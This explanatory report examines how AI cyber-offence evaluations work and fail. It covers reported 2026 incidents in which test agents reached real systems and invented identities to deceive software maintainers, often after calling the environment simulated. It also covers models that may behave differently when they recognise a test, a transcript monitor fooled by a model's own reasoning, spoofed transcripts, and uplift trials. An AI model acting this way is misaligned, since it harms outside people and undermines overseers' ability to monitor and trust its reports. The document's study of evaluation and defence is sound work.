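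Mills worried that a boxed cat wouldn't behave naturally. These models raise a more unusual problem of ecological validity, because they seem to have treated real systems outside the test as part of it. Testers therefore also have to ask whether a model can distinguish the test from the real world, and whether it behaves differently when it can.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to judge it, so the test understates the danger. Or it may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The test then overstates the danger, but only if the model can tell real settings from simulated ones, which models sometimes failed to do in the 2026 incidents.

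Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents, with an impossible task and an imitation internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, and only when they had correctly said that the environment was simulated. Anthropic can't be sure how much of this behaviour would occur in a real setting. The older Opus 4.6 took such actions in 21% of runs, so the results don't show a steady improvement across generations. The percentages are probably too high, because the program that ran the simulation pushed the models towards bad behaviour.

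In October, Anthropic and AISI each published a further analysis of AISI's incident. Both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better training had helped. AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were being cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Better scores in simulation alone can't show which explanation is right, since we would expect them in either case.

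### New controls

The testers first responded by restricting access. AISI began building the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations into its ranges. It also promised to add monitoring that could block actions during a run and to check that each task could be solved by the intended route. By late October, AISI had cut internet access in its CTF evaluations, according to XenoSpectrum.

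Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the conditions for resuming both. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model itself. Before each evaluation, testers must verify this restriction and confirm that the challenge is solvable. They must also state what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). This wording rule is sensible because an instruction remains valid even if the sandbox fails to block access, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to distrust the evidence it encounters.

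Each measure preserves a different part of the real setting. Like CAISI's allowlist, fine-grained controls can let an agent download approved tools, which was part of AISI's original reason for connecting its tests to the internet. But the agent can't contact people, so the test can't measure the abilities that the July incident exposed.

Live monitoring allows a more open connection. Anthropic will consider internet access for tests of unreleased models if it can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Such a test can show that an agent tried to deceive somebody, but not whether it would have succeeded, because the monitor ends the run first. Ending the run there is reasonable, and the tester still learns more than they would from a sealed range.

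But the monitor has to recognise the behaviour. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviewed transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the registry incident. The model's statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat it that way too. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, leaving only its actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Anthropic says its newer live monitors reliably catch these behaviours.

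Clear instructions also help, but a single reminder becomes less effective after a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when three further steps separated the reminder from the action.

Such instructions change what the test measures. A criminal wouldn't tell an agent to leave outsiders alone. If an agent obeys the instruction and never attempts a supply-chain attack, the tester learns about its obedience but not how well it could carry out such an attack.

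### Simulated outsiders

The remaining option is to simulate outside people and systems within the sandbox. To test GPT-6 Astra, AISI simulated difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The agent could not reach any real system. Other language models generated everything it saw, including the websites, the software projects and the people who ran them.

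According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Some of its actions resembled those of July, such as inventing identities to deceive developers. When AISI changed the prompt to forbid internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. The large effect of one sentence about scope suggests that the gap in AISI's July prompts mattered, although Astra is a different model from the ones involved then.

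Astra's reasoning makes the 60 cases difficult to classify. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, its reasoning always addressed whether its actions were in scope, but Astra often went ahead anyway. It tried to get the user's permission in 81% of these runs. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, which its reasoning sometimes identified as automated.

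Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real settings. But AISI points out that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated. AISI was running further experiments to find out how much believing the environment was simulated affected Astra's behavior.

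A simulation like this gives an agent the chance to deceive people and tamper with shared software, which an ordinary range does not. It is better at showing whether an agent will try than whether it would succeed. A language model playing a maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a person, and nobody has checked its responses against those of real maintainers. A language model wrote the human messages in Anthropic's own simulation, and Anthropic noticed that they could read that way. The Lincoln team's attack packets had a similar problem, but the model being tested can now notice the artefact by itself and change its behaviour.

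OpenAI has used a narrower design that needs less imitation. In a version of ExploitGym, it added a realistic but forbidden internal service that the agent could exploit to steal the flag. The service is working software, so another model doesn't have to generate its responses, and testers can see whether an agent attacks it. But the service has no people to deceive, and the agents were still suspicious. Astra often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how the trap was built.

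### METR's investigations

Outside investigators can check some of these conclusions. METR investigated the OpenAI incident on site in August and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Testers who rely on transcripts to catch rule-breaking therefore also need records that the agent can't alter. AISI discovered its own incident from network traffic, before anyone had read what the agent wrote.

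METR also scanned its own evaluations and said at the end of August that this initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR published a separate review of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied solely on the company's internal report from August and didn't have the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to independent evaluators. By late October, METR had not yet published its investigation of the four incidents or its review of the AISI incident. Until it does, most of the evidence about what the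 models believed comes from Anthropic, which trained them, and AISI, which put them online.

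## What isolated tests can say about uplift

To claim that a model provides uplift, evaluators have to specify a kind of attacker and show that this attacker achieves more with the model than with their existing tools, including a search engine. The test task has to resemble one the attacker would really face, and success at it has to make actual harm more likely.

A model meets Amazon's threshold for dangerous cyber capability if it would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, discover and exploit valuable new flaws, and if it helps more than other publicly available research or tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, lists this threshold alongside those of its other members. Several other companies refer only to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to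 judge for themselves what this means.

An agent's solo score does not compare how people perform with and without AI, so a high score may not mean that the AI helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial that made this comparison in another field, where language models do well on benchmarks. The researchers randomly gave 153 novices either AI or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance.

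### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a similar experiment on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that formed three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

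On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. But most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and RAND considers the evidence that novices benefit more to be limited. Dividing 157 people by skill and access to AI leaves small groups, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

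Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates there couldn't reveal much about uplift. In the same way, a range that every model fails can't separate the models. Results on individual questions were more informative and showed that novices with AI gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND attributes this to some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

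Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were also not statistically significant. The speedups may understate the benefit, because if AI helped some weaker participants finish at all, they probably lowered the AI group's average speed.

Half the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the help available from models with their safeguards on. AISI often switches safeguards off for its solo tests, so those tests are more relevant to an attacker who can remove or bypass safeguards.

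### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then tried the challenges again with Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour. Model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

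In the earlier trial, people used the 2025 models as chatbots and had eight hours to work. The retest changed both the model and the way of using it, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Running one of the 2025 models as an agent on the same challenges would help separate the two effects.

The retest also wasn't a second randomised trial, because RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves. But people in the earlier trial almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours, and the agent solved them in less than one. If a novice can install Claude Code and type similar prompts, the uplift on these particular tasks is very large. RAND concedes that installing the software may still deter some people. A trial that gave the agent to novices would show how many could use it.

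One model also used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning about companies that clean up incompletely after an attack. It also means at least one run began with an advantage that the human participants presumably lacked.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests cost more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attackers alone can't measure. Some contests already pit live opponents against each other. In February 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a college competition in which teams protected networks from human attackers. Claude came 10th of 28, although the attackers targeted it less aggressively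 than they did the human teams.

### People and agents in the same contest

RAND's two studies suggest that an agent can do better alone than a person who consults a chatbot. A live contest at an American university produced a similar result. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 contestants as they worked on 17 new challenges over 24 hours. Each of them could use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. Tang and colleagues also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same challenges.

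The best combination scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Its model access cost $96.32. The score overstates what a user could expect from an agent chosen beforehand, because it is the best of 12, but the stronger agents generally beat most of the human teams.

Tang and colleagues read 2,299 messages between the contestants and the AI assistant and found that contestants often held it back by writing poor prompts or leaving out information it needed. As the contest went on, teams handed over larger parts of the work. Some less skilled contestants just kept asking for the answer. The agents avoided these problems by writing their own prompts and running their own tools.

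Experience with AI could partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Contestants who knew little about hacking but had used AI on many security problems achieved competitive scores, while some with more hacking knowledge but little experience of AI solved few challenges. These groups were small, but the result suggests that "novice" is too vague a description of an attacker. An uplift study should record participants' skill with AI as well as their hacking skill.

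Everyone in the study had the assistant, so the results can't show how much the assistant improved anyone's score. They do show that adding a person to a model doesn't always produce a better attacker than the model alone. An agent's solo score can therefore be higher than the score a novice would get by working with the same model step by step. It can also be lower than the score an expert would get, if the expert can supply the one step the agent can't do.

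A larger contest, NeuroGrid, had a comparison group but no random assignment. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 AI-agent teams finished at least one of 36 challenges, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The AI teams had chosen to enter as AI teams, so they may already have been more skilled or determined.

The size of the AI teams' advantage depended on which teams were compared. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published by the contest's host, Hack The Box, reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams among all active participants, but only 1.7 times among teams that had completed a challenge. Many human-only teams had evidently solved nothing, perhaps because they gave up early. A trial would need to distinguish teams that gave up from teams that were unable to continue.

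### Capability and risk

Even a well-designed uplift trial measures only part of the risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a risk assessment must identify a harmful use and estimate how often attackers will adopt it and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a harmful use and measures whether the model can do the task reliably, but reliability is only one influence on how often attackers will adopt that use.

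Adoption is expected to depend mostly on what attackers gain. A tool is attractive if it reduces costs, lets an attacker pursue more victims at once, requires little expertise or helps avoid defences. The damage then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it enables new kinds of attack and how many people it turns into attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is fraudulent email. Language models could write convincing messages by late 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported cases in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden fall in attacks that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away website names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited these attackers. If so, a model could get a perfect score for writing such emails without causing many more attacks.

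Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that slow adoption could also explain the figures, and one year was a short time to look for an effect. Attackers have since found more uses for AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attack in February 2026 by a person with little skill who used several commercial AI services. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices whose owners relied on weak passwords with no second login check. This is direct evidence that AI can contribute to real attacks by unskilled people. It also supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's broader point, because an attack on weak passwords requires little of the ability that ExploitGym measures.

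Google DeepMind's framework is one way to choose more relevant tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues grouped the AI-related incidents they had studied into seven typical attack chains, then looked for bottlenecks, the stages where AI might reduce an attacker's costs most. They built 50 challenges covering different stages, including some neglected in other tests, such as evading defences and staying inside a network.

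Building a test around known attack bottlenecks brings it closer to measuring uplift because it starts with the difficulties attackers already have. A high score means little if the stage is easy without AI, but even partial success may matter a lot if the stage normally takes an expert several weeks. However, evaluators identify bottlenecks from records of past attacks, and attackers who avoid detection leave fewer records.

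Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test consisted of 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask an AI assistant. They judged this use of AI to be only a moderate risk, but none of the questions concerned initial access or movement between machines, so the test couldn't have shown whether the assistants were useful for either stage.

### What a 6-in-10 success means

A version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones range in 6 of 10 attempts. The agent began with initial access and faced no active defenders, so a company assessing its own network can treat 60% as an estimate of the success rate for an attacker who is already inside and unopposed.

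For a company outside the range, that figure has to be multiplied by the chance of getting in and the chance of not being stopped. Nobody has measured these for Mythos Preview, so the following values are purely hypothetical. If the attacker gets into 30% of the companies it tries, and defenders fail to stop half of those intrusions, the calculation is:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.09

The attacker would succeed against 9% of the companies. Even if the two invented figures were exactly right, ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so the 9% figure could be as low as 4% or as high as 13%.

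Getting into a network can be a separate obstacle. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on simulated attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos was the only one to succeed without a stolen login, although three others also took full control of a network. But Booz Allen warns in *The Offensive Frontier* against treating a complete attack as the threshold for danger. A model that can do only part of an intrusion may still save a human attacker a lot of time.

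A longer attack gives defenders more time to stop it, but the time taken doesn't affect the score in a range with no active defenders. Both Astra models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI agent responded to the attack. If defenders had a 10% chance of ending the attack in each hour, a 15.4-hour run would have about a 20% chance of finishing, and a 42.6-hour run would have about a 1% chance. Two models with the same score could therefore pose very different levels of danger to a monitored company.

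Multiplying the attacker's average chance of getting into a company by the average chance of then avoiding being stopped can understate the attacker's success if the companies that are easy to enter also have weak monitoring. Suppose half the companies are neglected, and the attacker gets into 55% of them and avoids being stopped 90% of the time. In the well-run half, these figures are 5% and 10%. The averages across all companies are 30% and 50%, which multiply to 15%, but the attacker succeeds against about 25% of companies, nearly all of them neglected. The chance of avoiding being stopped has to be measured at the companies the attacker gets into.

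The adjustments so far have only lowered the original 60%, but attack routes missing from the range can raise the figure. The Last Ones has no employees to deceive and no outside suppliers to attack through. Suppose such routes would independently give the attacker control of 20% of companies. Starting from the original 9%, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.91 × 0.80), or about 27%. If the other routes worked against 60% of companies, the total would be about 64%, slightly higher than the score on the range. Real attacks could therefore succeed more or less often than the score.

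These figures alone don't measure uplift, which also depends on how often the attacker would succeed without AI. A success rate of 27% would be a small gain for a skilled group that could already succeed against 25% of the companies with ordinary tools, but a much larger one for a beginner who would otherwise succeed against 1%. Even with little change in its success rate, the skilled group could benefit by working faster. If AI let it attack 100 companies in the time it used to need for 10, it would have about 27 victims instead of two or three.

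### Sealed tests as early warnings

Testers can accept all these objections and still defend sealed tests as early warnings. For that purpose, a test needs to identify quickly and cheaply which models need closer examination or stronger safeguards, even if it can't predict the number of victims.

RAND's two studies show why it helps to test quickly. Aguirre and colleagues published their trial in May 2026, but its participants had used models from 2025. The retest found that models available in April could already solve the challenges that had defeated those participants. A government that relied only on the human trial would have learned that chatbots helped little, but only after agents had made that result a poor guide to the danger.

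After AISI tested the Astra models on the Zero Energy range, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that AI progress had changed the risks for all organisations. AISI hadn't measured how much the models would help a human attacker. It also found that a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the start easier than the range's designers had intended. These limits are good reasons not to turn the result into an estimate of attacks on real companies, but much weaker reasons to delay improving defences, since many of those improvements would be useful anyway.

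An isolated test can't warn of an ability it doesn't measure, such as deceiving people. A warning also becomes less useful once every new model triggers it. Sperisen and colleagues think contest tasks and cyber ranges without defenders are approaching this point.

### From precaution to "Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI has used sealed tests fairly explicitly as warnings. Its High threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI examined past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: developing advanced exploits, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid discovery. It matched these skills to its contest tasks, its cyber range and CVE-Bench.

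OpenAI describes excellent results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. A model that falls short on any one test stays below the threshold, as GPT-5.2-Codex did because it wasn't consistent enough. Passing all three means a model might have High capability but doesn't establish that it does, so OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High only as a precaution.

Other evidence suggested that the model still had serious weaknesses. It passed 12 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's range but failed the one devoted to evading a monitoring system. It also solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios. OpenAI's standard for passing was lenient, since the model needed to succeed only once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario about 81% of the time.

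The precaution was reasonable because a lack of safeguards could help someone carry out a serious attack, whereas unnecessary safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, some of whom have to verify their identity to keep using advanced security functions. But the claim that the tests are "necessary" fits autonomous attacks better than uplift. A model that fails one stage by itself could still be extremely useful to an expert who can do that stage.

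A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can invent and carry out complete new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused the internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

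By 1 September, OpenAI had gone from being unable to rule out Critical to believing that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence, part of which came from ExploitBench and from the 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. While working on those 20, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws, which it couldn't have remembered from published accounts.

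The expert-led tests were stronger evidence because their targets were hardened. Astra escaped the sandbox of a complete browser, and on an operating system it combined several previously unknown flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI supplied the source code and standard research tools.

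The caveats about The Last Ones don't apply to these successes, at least as evidence that Astra can attack hardened software by itself. A single working attack on a real browser proves that such an attack is possible, even if the browser is unrepresentative. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI had to infer this broader ability from a few expert-led tests and its benchmarks. Irregular did not see Astra defeat a fully hardened target, which is a reason for some caution about that inference.

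The evidence also supports the first route to Critical better than the second, because the targets were individual pieces of software and not a defended company network. OpenAI needed only one route, and neither requires a comparison with what skilled attackers can already do. Astra's Critical rating is therefore a judgement about what the model can do by itself. Measuring its uplift would require giving it to some attackers and not others.
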